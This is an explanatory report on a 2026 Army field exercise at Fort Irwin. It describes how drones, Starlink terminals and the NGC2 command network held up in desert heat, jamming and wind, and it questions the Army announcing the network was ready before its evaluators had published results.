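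DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) is a first-hand account of four days at the site. Temperatures passed 100°F (38°C), and fine dust stuck to the drones' lenses. Soldiers said some drones overheated and others lost their connection behind ridges higher than the soldiers were used to in Colorado. When the opposing force jammed the drones, their video broke up until the operators flew them higher. High winds also limited how far the drones could fly.

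Most of these problems came from conditions that would affect many machines at once:

| Problem | Which machines it could affect |
|---|---|
| Batteries and electronics overheat | Every unit with the same inadequate cooling |
| A ridge blocks the radio link | Any drone that needs a clear path to its antenna |
| Jamming disrupts the video | Any drone using the same frequencies without protection |
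| Strong wind shortens flights | Any drone too light or weak for it |
| An unidentified drone malfunctions in an early test | Perhaps only that drone |

Anduril's Bolt-M, a small drone that can carry an explosive charge, appears to have a systematic failure. One soldier said that it would overheat if he kept it in the air too long while searching for targets. The company's staff had given soldiers a "cheat sheet" on what to do when this happened, which suggests that the weakness is in the model rather than in one unit, and that an identical replacement would overheat too. Anduril acknowledged the overheating and said it was speeding up changes to the drone's software, cooling and operating procedures.

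The Perimeter 8, a hybrid-electric drone with water cooling, worked day and night despite the heat, according to the squadron's commander. Designers can therefore allow for desert heat, though water cooling may be too heavy for a drone that a soldier has to carry.

The heat also slowed down Starlink satellite terminals, and soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in ice water over them, according to Spider's Web's *Starlink przegrzał się na pustyni. Ratowali internet mokrą koszulką* (2026). SpaceX designs some terminals to protect their electronics by reducing their data rate when they get hot. If the Army used one of those models, the terminals may have worked as intended but still given soldiers less capacity than they needed.

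The Wall Street Journal also reported on the exercise. According to a Russian summary of its report in Moskovsky Komsomolets, servers overheated, and soldiers flew drones for only half their maximum flight time to save battery power and avoid losing them. Sky News Arabia's summary says soldiers made little use of the drones' autonomous functions or AI tools. The exercise therefore revealed more about batteries, cooling and radio links than about whether the AI makes good decisions. Military officials told the Journal that sharing data had cut the time needed to plan missions and brief troops by two thirds.

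Soldiers told DefenseScoop that they had to share the airspace with other aircraft and chose to make more, shorter flights, so short flights don't always mean that a drone has failed. Scouts using another drone, the Neros Archer, said they had not had a crash at Fort Irwin since they began using an antenna on a tripod. One platoon that had lost two of its armoured vehicles used a drone to destroy enemy vehicles, in simulation, while the platoon stayed hidden.

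The Army kept manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would have to solve problems alone, as they might in war. This also made failures harder to explain. A soldier using Teledyne FLIR's Rogue 1 drone reported a 30-second delay. A company spokesman called that claim "suspect" and said the operators had received very little training. Without the drone's logs, an outsider can't tell whether the cause was the soldier, the drone or the network.

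The Army's test command compared soldiers' complaints with digital logs, but it concentrated on the Next Generation Command and Control network, which combines communications, data and AI tools for commanders. Army leaders called the exercise a success the day it ended. Three days later, on 1 August, the Army said the network was ready for wider use, according to Quinn (2026), in *Army Eyes Broad NGC2 Rollout After Successful Prototype Campaign*. The test command was still working on its results and had none to share when DefenseScoop published its account on 11 August. By 21 September, III Armored Corps, another large formation, was receiving the network, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*.

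Army leaders could draw on ten months of earlier trials and may have seen preliminary findings from Fort Irwin. GAO, too, recommends frequent trials followed by quick improvements. But the Army announced its decision before its evaluators had published anything outsiders could compare it with.
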